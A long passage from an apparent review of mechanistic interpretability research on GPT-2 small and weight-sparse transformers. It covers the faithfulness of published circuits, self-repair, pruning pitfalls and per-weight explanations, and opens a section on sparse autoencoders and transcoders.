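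### What the scores showed and what the circuit left out

Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit reduced the logit difference by 0.46, leaving 87% of the full model's value. The remaining difference corresponds to odds of about 22 to 1 in favour of the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two should still perform alike. They did when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But an automatic search for the sets of heads whose removal would make the two differ most found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

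A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, matched the whole model's performance more closely than the full circuit did, to within 0.1. But it did much worse than the full circuit when the researchers removed random heads or whole classes of heads, so its closer match did not make it a more complete explanation.

The circuit contains no MLPs, and Wang and colleagues left all twelve running normally. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but the model could no longer do the task when they removed the other eleven together. The MLPs must therefore contribute something the circuit does not describe. Wang and colleagues also did not explain how the S-inhibition heads find the repeated name, or what the normalisation steps do.

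The circuit also doesn't explain why the model predicts a name at all. It covers only the choice between two names, and the model gave the right one an average probability of only 49%. The success rate depends on how success is measured and which sentences are used. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) took the model's most likely next token as its answer in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and found 92% accuracy on their own sentences.

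Wang and colleagues also tested the model on passages outside the 15 templates. These passages repeat both names, which should disrupt a mechanism that relies on repetition. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. They acknowledged that someone could have found such passages without knowing about the circuit, and that they did not fully understand how the model processes them.

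### Years, repeated words and days of the week

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any number above 32 is a valid continuation. On 10,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave valid years an average of 81.7 percentage points more total probability than invalid ones.

In their circuit, seven attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where MLPs 9 and 10 raise the probability of the years after it. MLP 11 does the same, but mostly for the next fifty years or so. To test the circuit, the researchers ran the rest of the model on sentences in which the start year ended in 01, so that almost any year would be valid. The model's advantage for valid years fell to 72.7 points, about 89% of the original. When they instead ran only the circuit on the 01 sentences,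 the model favoured invalid years by 36.6 points.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) starts with a part of the model instead of a task. It studies head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love" because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war". The head seemed to work against the right answer in the Mary-and-John task, but it is useful on ordinary text because it prevents mistaken copying.

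Part of the evidence comes directly from the weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. To find out how much of the head's work this covers, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does and calculated

effect explained = 1 − (D with only copy suppression kept / D with the head's direct effect ablated)

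D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The result, 76.9%, is a share of what one head contributes directly to the output, but it holds across ordinary web text, unlike the results for template-based circuits.

The explanation is still of limited use for prediction, because the test used the head's attention and the earlier layers' predictions from a real run of the model. McDougall and colleagues also say they do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word, or how strongly.

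The work on days of the week is more preliminary. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues used seven prompts, one for each day, such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Head 9.1 was the only head whose own output ranked the right day above the other six every time. Head 10.3 mostly copied the day in the prompt. These two heads were responsible for most of the model's success on the task but could not do it alone. When the researchers replaced activity everywhere else with its average, the two heads also needed three heads from layer 8, and under a harsher ablation they needed a sixth head as well. The same pattern extended to months and numbers.

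Some heads belong to several of these circuits. Heads 8.8 and 9.1 appear in both the greater-than circuit and the days circuit. Head 10.7 also worked against the right answer in the days task, which is consistent with copy suppression.

### Cataloguing the heads, and starting from layer 0

A circuit shows what a head does in one task, which may be a small part of what it does overall. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* therefore examined the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, and the researchers concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

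For example, head 10.2 copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and helps complete web addresses. The researchers confirmed this without the autoencoder by ablating each head in the layer on test sentences for each task. Ablating head 10.2 did the most damage on both.

The catalogue also showed a difference between two heads that had looked redundant. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both continue repeated sequences, but 5.1 does so mainly when at least two tokens in a row match. When the researchers altered real examples of such matches so that only one token matched, head 5.1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

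A list of what a head does is much less than an explanation. Ten features may not cover everything the head does, and people have to judge whether those features belong together. The list also doesn't show how a head determines where to attend. Someone who knows that head 10.2 copies digits and completes web addresses still cannot calculate its output on new text.

Describing the model completely, layer by layer, would avoid these gaps. Layer 0 is the easiest place to start because its input vector depends only on the token and its position. One attempt to do this by hand from the weights found that about 60 of the 768 dimensions contain nearly all the position information, mostly as straight lines and regular waves, and little of the token information.

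Even here, the normalisation step required an approximation. In one example, the estimated match between a query and the keys was 0.5 to 1 too low. An error that is the same at every position does not change where a head attends, but the MLP that follows depends on the actual values. Later layers are even harder to analyse because their inputs also mix information from other positions.

### Self-repair

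When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the heads that produce the output of the Mary-and-John circuit, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The eight strongest of these are the backup class in the table above.

This is self-repair, the compensation that researchers also call the hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text in several model families. Their formula is

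self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

ΔDE is the change in a head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to the logit of the correct next token. Δlogit is the change in that token's final logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5 and ablation reduces this to zero. If the final logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model have made up 0.3 of the 0.5 lost.

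The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the loss from removing the head, and the prediction improved. Researchers therefore can't correct for it by scaling every ablation result by a fixed percentage.

Several mechanisms contribute to this effect. Normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of the effect. Some MLP neurons also contribute. They normally erase part of what earlier layers have written, and they erase less when removing a head leaves less to erase.

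Copy suppression works similarly. Once the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have little to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that these heads account for 39% of self-repair in the Mary-and-John task. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more when the copying stops.

It is not clear why models develop this ability. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spare parts. But McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole reason.

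Self-repair makes it hard to divide a behaviour among the parts that produce it, because the loss from removing a head depends on which other heads remain to compensate. Ablating each of the 144 heads separately and adding up the losses would therefore not show how much of the behaviour each head accounts for.

### Do the published circuits survive re-testing?

The score of 87% depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues tested the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the test with small changes, such as:

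- ablating the connections between parts instead of whole heads
- using resample ablation instead of mean ablation
- ablating heads at every word instead of only the positions outside the circuit

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, where the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Others fell below 0%, where it favours the wrong name. The test that best matches the circuit as described ablates connections and distinguishes between positions. Its median score was well above 100%.

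Averages also hid large differences between sentences. Scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the whole model gives the two names almost equal probability and the formula divides by a number close to zero. The spread was wide even without these outliers, so a circuit can match the model on average and still predict its behaviour poorly on a particular sentence.

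Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a randomly chosen example, the circuit and the whole model are equally likely to do better.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the performance of the whole model.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than connections added at random.

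The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. Two circuits that researchers had written by hand into small models passed all three, so the tests can be passed, but they are strict. A circuit that did very slightly worse than the model on every example would fail the equivalence test, though it might be accurate enough for most purposes. Shi and colleagues also found that the published circuits were far from random selections of parts.

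Another approach is to compare the methods that find circuits. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues scores each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If *f* is the faithfulness of the circuit containing a share *k* of the connections, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

CMD is more relevant than CPR for predicting the model, because it measures how far a circuit is from matching the model, with 0 as the best value. CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task better. A circuit without the negative heads might outperform the whole model, which would raise its CPR but worsen its CMD.

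Methods that estimate each part's importance, or learn which parts to keep, found the best circuits. The benchmark also tested how well methods locate the variables of a proposed algorithm inside a model. A method trained on examples of the variable did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

GPT-2 small could do only one of the benchmark's four tasks. It scored 92% on the Mary-and-John sentences but 10% or less on arithmetic, school science questions and multiple-choice questions about colours. The benchmark therefore adds little to the list of behaviours that researchers have explained in this model.

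*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and discarding parts whose contribution was unstable. They also located variables substantially better by using non-linear translations. That improvement needs checking, because Sutter and colleagues found that such translations can score perfectly even on untrained networks.

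By 2026 the circuit's fame had become a problem for testing, because an AI system that seems to rediscover the circuit may just be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 that names the main classes of heads but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

### How much of the model this covers

This table uses the five grades introduced at the start, which range from more examples of a known task (Grade 1) to results derived without running the model (Grade 5).

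| Behaviour | Parts | Share accounted for | Tested on | Grade reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 26 heads | 87% of the logit difference, with the original ablation | 15 templates | 1, with isolated results at 2 and 3 |
| Picking a later year | 7 heads, 4 MLPs | About 89% of the probability difference | 1 template | 1 |
| Suppressing copied words | Head 10.7 | 76.9% of the head's direct effect | Web text | None for the model's output |
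| Naming the next day | 2 main heads, up to 4 more | Most of the work | 7 prompts | 1 |

The two isolated results concern the role of "and", which shows how the mechanism responds to changes in the sentence, and passages that repeat both names. The greater-than circuit also works in some related tasks. None of these explanations is close to Grade 4, which is prediction on any ordinary text.

After accounting for known overlaps, the four explanations involve at most 35 of the 144 heads. Those heads contain about 7 million weights, or less than 6% of the model. This overstates the coverage, since most heads have other functions that the circuits do not describe. The MLPs hold almost half of the model's weights, but only the greater-than circuit includes a definite role for any MLP, and it covers a single kind of sentence.

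None of these studies gives a figure for how much of GPT-2 small as a whole has been explained. The percentages in the table cannot be combined into one, because they measure different things on different inputs.

The closest thing to a broad figure comes from *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024). They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the twelve attention layers and recovered between 76% and 99% of the loss, relative to zero ablation. Each score covers a single attention layer, and none includes the MLPs. In most layers, they could interpret at least three quarters of the active features they sampled, but calculating how strongly each feature responds still requires the model's real activations.

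## Does training a model with mostly zero weights make it understandable?

The published circuits in GPT-2 small consist largely of whole attention heads. Each head contains about 197,000 weights and usually serves other functions too. Gao and colleagues tried to make circuits simpler during training instead of separating these functions afterwards. They forced most of a model's weights to zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections, and then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple behaviours. These circuits consist of individual neurons, channels and the weights between them.

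### Training with most weights at zero

The models follow GPT-2's design with a few changes. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which Gao and colleagues call channels. They read at most 256 tokens at a time. The training text was Python code that OpenAI generated with versions of GPT-4. About 10 billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to the full variety of Python.

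Each training step first updates all the weights as usual, including those that are currently zero. It then keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. A removed connection can therefore return if later updates make its weight large enough. Every matrix keeps the same share of its weights. This share starts at 100% and usually falls to its target over the first half of training, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also let only the largest quarter of activations pass through at many points inside the model.

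In an ordinary model, any neuron can take input from every channel, so training can spread one concept over hundreds of them. A neuron with only a few connections can't use a concept stored that way, so sparsity favours keeping each concept in one place. A second reason, given in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post from the same project, is that setting weights to exactly zero is a simple way to rule out interference weights, which are connections that exist only because overlapping features interfere with each other.

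Gao and colleagues left one component dense, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token. The table is easy to interpret, and it removes the need to store common token pairs in the sparse weights.

### Finding the circuit for a task

In each of the 20 tasks, the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable was defined as a set, or "+=" if it was defined as a string. In others, it has to choose whether to end a line with a colon, or whether to open a file for reading or writing.

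To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues divided the model into nodes. A node is a neuron, one number in a head's query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. Every node gets a switch. With the switch on, the node works normally, and with it off, its activity stays at its average over the training distribution. A second round of training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the switches, to minimise

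task loss + λ × number of nodes switched on

where λ sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. For each model and task they ran the pruning 256 times to find good settings. They also rescaled the circuit's final scores, because pruned models were often badly calibrated.

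At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. The circuits were also necessary, since performance collapsed without them.

The choice of ablation also mattered. In early experiments, the researchers used activation patching between the two versions of each example, which made good scores much easier to get. But both versions used the same variable name, so patching never disturbed the part of the model that copies the name, and the resulting circuits left it out. Replacing activity with its average over all of the training text removes the name as well, so the circuit has to include the copying.

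Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions of Python code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, probably because a wider model has more possible connections to choose from. This is the most encouraging result for reaching GPT-2's level this way, although it comes from small models.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a stand-in for understanding, so they studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so the other 17 are probably harder to explain.

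### How a model closes a string

Python programmers can write a string as 'hello' or "hello", but the two marks have to match. The task uses only strings that open right after a parenthesis, as in print("hello"), because the model always treats that parenthesis and the mark together as one token. The circuit for closing the string has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP write to two channels. One channel is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
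2. A head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. At the end of the string, its query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and skips the words in between.
3. The head copies the type to the last position. A positive value raises the score of the closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

These steps are a short program in which every number can be followed. The circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences spans 26 heads with about 5 million weights. That task is harder, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but no one has come close to explaining any behaviour in GPT-2 small with nine weights.

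The account simplifies the model in one place, by treating the query at the end of the string as constant when it is only approximately so. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a single value on all kinds of Python text, the model's loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so treating it as constant removes about 18% of what it contributes.

The circuit's four main parts have 41 edges in total, and closing strings uses only nine. The other 32 connect the same parts to the rest of the model and may matter on other text. Gao and colleagues checked what the nodes do across the whole training distribution and found that some, but not all, keep a single meaning. One node that does is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found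 this circuit by reading the weights, without choosing a task first.

### How a model counts brackets, and where it fails

A Python list can contain other lists. A flat list ends with one closing bracket, but at the end of the last row of a nested list, two are due. The model has to choose between one and two. On the account of Gao and colleagues, it does so in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket switches on three channels, which act as bracket detectors.
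2. A head in layer 2 adds up the detectors and averages the result over all the text so far. It can do this because its query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every position. It writes the average to one channel as a measure of depth.
3. A head in layer 4 turns this measure into a yes-or-no answer. The head has an attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the text for attention. In a flat list, the depth signal is too weak to beat the sink, and the head outputs almost nothing. In a nested list, the signal wins and the head raises the score of the double bracket.

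The second step contains a flaw, because an average is not a count. Roughly,

depth signal = c × opening brackets so far / tokens so far

where c is a constant. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give a signal of 0.1c, but the same two among 200 tokens give only 0.01c, although the list is still nested.

Gao and colleagues derived two predictions from this. First, stray opening brackets earlier in the text should raise the average and make a flat list look nested. When they put unmatched brackets in a code comment, which has no effect on the program, the model closed a flat list with two brackets. Second, a very long nested list should weaken the signal until the model closes it with one bracket. This also happened, and the failures closely followed the strength of the depth channel.

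Both tests used the whole model, not just the pruned circuit, so a wrong account of the circuit would probably not have predicted the full model's failures.

The long-list failure also appeared in ordinary dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues conclude that it is not specific to sparse training. The dense models may average over the text in the same way, or they may fail on long lists for some other reason. Either way, the result is useful for predicting dense models, because studying a readable sparse model suggested a weakness to look for in models that can't be read the same way.

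Among the circuits described so far, this is the clearest case of Grade 3, the prediction of an unseen failure. But it rests on only two predictions, both about one narrow task. A tester might have tried stray brackets without looking inside the model, though long lists are a less obvious choice. The account gives the direction of each failure, but the length at which the model starts to fail depends on the exact weights.

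The bracket circuit is also less tidy than the quote circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. To keep the description short, the researchers removed 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed to repeat or amplify the same signal, along with another 1,217 edges, and rescaled the rest to compensate. In one case, they replaced a later layer's contribution to the depth channel with a fixed multiple of the earlier layer's. This raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token on general Python text, compared with 0.004 for removing the contribution altogether. Gao and colleagues warn that careless rescaling can hide overlapping features, and they doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

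The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it. When the name appears again, another head uses that copy to find the definition and retrieve the type. The parts involved have 100 edges. Gao and colleagues present this explanation only as what they believe the model does.

### What the method costs, and what stays mixed

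Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones to run as well as to train. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on full blocks, but only about 60 trillion on the circuits that could skip the zeros. Better software and training methods that leave fewer neurons permanently inactive could recover some of the lost efficiency, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind cannot match the computing efficiency of dense ones. They do not expect to train or fully interpret the most capable models this way, and aim instead for an understandable model at the level of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor.

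Size is the other obstacle. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as an open problem a year later. All of GPT-2 small's 124 million weights can be nonzero, and it was trained on ordinary English, which is more varied than synthetic Python. Nobody has yet trained a sparse model that matches GPT-2 small on ordinary English and is interpretable throughout.

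Many features stay mixed even in the small models. In the more complex tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things, though less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might solve this, but also that a little overlap may be useful to a model.

Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they activate. One in the bracket task has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. Others activate more strongly as the text goes on, which lets an attention head favour recent tokens. A description such as "active inside a list" is not enough to predict what such a node does. One test of how common this problem is forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. The circuits could still perform many of the tasks, but the results were noisy. Allowing more nonzero weights generally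 made this restriction easier to meet but also made the circuits larger, so models that did better on one measure of interpretability tended to do worse on the other. Nodes whose exact strength matters are one reason why the circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Most people who want to understand a model already have a dense one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models together with bridges, which translate activations between a sparse model and a dense one. Each attention layer and each MLP has a bridge before it, made up of an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back.

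The training rewards translated activations that match the other model's real ones. It also rewards making the two models interchangeable partway through a calculation. For example, if the dense model runs the first three layers, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers, the output should be close to what the dense model would have produced alone. With L places to switch there are 2ᴸ possible mixtures, so the researchers trained only on those with a single switch from one model to the other.

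The researchers tested the bridges on four-layer models by editing the sparse model and carrying the edit over to the dense one. In the first test, the text contained a double-quoted string. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel as if the quotation mark were single, translated the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second test, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines beginning with "while" from lines beginning with "return". The dense model became more likely to end "return True" with a colon, as if the line had been "while True", but the effect was weaker.

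The edits show that a channel in the readable model corresponds to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model carries out the same steps before and after that point. Gao and colleagues ran only two tests, on nodes they picked by hand, and call the results preliminary. Using bridges also requires training a sparse model first. The researchers suggest limiting this extra training by covering only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

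A cheaper option is to make an existing model's weights sparse after training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced a weight matrix W with the product of two mostly zero matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can ablate it like a neuron. When Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix, they needed less than 1% of the data that rival methods use to train their replacements. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once, the small errors added up, so they had to retrain the nonzero values. The resulting model is close to GPT-2 small but not identical to it. On tasks such as the Mary-and-John sentences, their circuits needed fewer connections than those of rival methods to reach the same scores under mean ablation. Circuits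 with fewer connections are easier to draw, but researchers still have to work out what each unit means.

Other researchers limit how many neurons are active instead of how many weights are nonzero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP, of which only eight can be active at a time. A language model then described 100 neurons and used each description to pick out the texts on which the neuron responds. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted the stories equally well. Guessing would score 50%.

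Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons alone reproduce 95% of that probability. One of them responds to hunger. When the researchers forced its activation strongly negative, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. In 15 further examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, whereas a circuit from Gao and colleagues has to work on every example of a task.

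### Does pruning find what the model really does?

Pruning selects for circuits that do the task well with few nodes, whether or not they do it the same way as the whole model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Jacob Drori, 2026) tests whether this matters. Drori trained two-layer models on simple English stories, one dense and three sparse, with between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights each.

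There were three tasks. In the first, the model continued a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the second, a simpler version of the Mary-and-John task, it completed sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the right answer is "her". In the third, it chose between a full stop and a question mark.

The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then compared the circuits with the models they came from and found four problems.

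The first came from a nonsense task, in which Drori changed the answers to the "he" or "she" task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this from stories, yet pruning found circuits of about 30 nodes that gave the required word more than 95% probability. The real task needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore build a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, although the larger size is some warning of this.

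One circuit left out a step that the model relies on. In the full model, a head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name, but in the pruned circuit the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the values it kept are large at names and tiny everywhere else, so the average carries only the name's gender. Drori concludes that the full model could not have worked this way.

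Pruning also changed what some nodes represent. In the pruned model, one node in the punctuation circuit distinguishes questions from statements. In the full model, that node's activity at the end of a sentence does not indicate whether the sentence was a question.

The last problem is the most serious for prediction. In every sentence that Drori used to prune the model for the second task, the two people were of opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule gives the right pronoun. The full model was right 81% of the time on such sentences, so it could not have been using the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well on the original sentences.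 Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so someone using one to predict the model's behaviour would have expected it to fail on sentences it usually gets right.

More varied sentences would have shown that the rule was wrong in this case. On a larger model and a less familiar task, researchers may not know which rules their examples fail to tell apart.

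Part of the problem may come from normalisation, which, as in self-repair, amplifies whatever remains after a removal, so a few nodes can produce the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They also did better on sentences with matching genders in one model but worse in another, so fixing the scaling does not solve the problem.

An important difference between the two studies is that Gao and colleagues replaced the pruned nodes' activity with averages, while Drori mostly used zeros because they gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for choosing between "he" and "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. One commenter on the post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite, but called the evidence about changed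 nodes "very crisp". Another had seen similar failures when pruning models they had split into components. With enough components to choose from, a search can remove important ones whose effects cancel out, so that the pruned model still gives the right answer but for the wrong reason. The commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant components to ablate, since errors that cancel in one combination will usually not cancel in another.

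Drori criticises the pruning, not sparse training itself. This casts doubt on the figure of 16, because pruning produced every circuit behind that comparison, and a more faithful method might give a different ratio. The evidence for the quote and bracket circuits is stronger, because Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of the nodes by patching activations, and the bracket account correctly predicted mistakes in the unpruned model. Many of Drori's circuits, by contrast, misrepresented how the full model behaves on new inputs.

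### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from individual weights rather than from a chosen task, as circuit analysis does. They asked whether a short rule can describe when a particular weight matters, on any text from the training distribution. They sampled nonzero MLP weights from four models: a sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense story model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on mixed text.

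For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read those passages and wrote 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. A rule might be "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, the researchers let the weight work only where the rule holds and calculated

recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

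A recovery of 1 means that all of the weight's useful effect comes from positions where the rule holds. The researchers also kept the weight active only where the rule does not hold, which should recover almost nothing. A rule passed if the first recovery was at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25. It also had to apply to no more than half of all positions, because the rule "always" would get a perfect recovery while explaining nothing. A rule that picked half the positions at random would recover about half the effect and fail.

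The table gives the share of nonzero weights that have a passing rule. The test in the last column is the strictest because a rule has to do reliably well on average across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
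| Dense, mixed text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models widens as the test gets stricter. In the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the differences in score between weights persisted from one sample of text to the next, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m, so many of the dense models' apparent successes were luck. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier version of the study, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the results on one new sample. The ten-sample figures better indicate how many weights have a dependable rule.

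Weights with a larger effect on the loss were easier to explain. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights whose removal raised the loss by at least 0.0001 nats per token had a dependable rule. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to about 30 percentage points under the looser test, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

Looking at single weights can reveal structure that a neuron's overall activity hides. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and several of its nine nonzero input weights handle numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits. A neuron in the sparse story model seems to detect verbs of speech. Some of its inputs respond to "said" or "whispered", but others lower its activity after "thought" and "believed", and others respond to commas and full stops.

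The failures are partly due to the limited range of rules the method can express. Most of the rules use only the current token, and the rest rarely use tokens more than two or three positions away. For example, one weight in the quote circuit keeps the model from closing a string too early. A quotation mark on its own doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string, so the best rule for this weight scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, but 0.83 when they could use tokens up to eight positions back. These short functions also can't express rules about meaning, such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some of the unexplained weights may have simple explanations that the method can't represent.

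Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim correctly add that most of a sparse model's parameters are accounted for, because zero weights need no explanation. But the zeros contribute nothing to the output, and at least 85% of the weights that produce the model's behaviour have no dependable rule yet. The existing rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it then does to the output, so even a complete set would not be enough to calculate the next token.

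## Can an ordinary model's computation be split into understandable parts?

Understanding a sparse model trained from scratch does not explain GPT-2 small. To explain an existing model, researchers look for parts that are smaller than attention heads and easier to interpret than neurons, although some now argue that neurons are already readable enough. One approach rewrites the model's activations as combinations of features, and a newer one splits the model's weights into parts.

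### Rewriting a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder works in two steps. An encoder turns a vector of activations *x* into a much longer list *a* of feature strengths, most of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's strength by a fixed vector for that feature and adds up the results to get *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. Training minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × sparsity penalty on a

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. A larger λ usually makes the features easier to read but loses more of the original activity.

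An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, but not how the model gets from one state to the next. A transcoder addresses this by reading an MLP's input and predicting its output, so it can stand in for the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders at Anthropic to minimise

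Σ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here yˡ is the real output of the MLP in layer *l*, and ŷˡ is the sum of the contributions to it from features in that layer and all earlier ones. In the penalty, aᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, ‖wᵢ‖ is the overall size of its decoder vectors and *c* is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strong they are.

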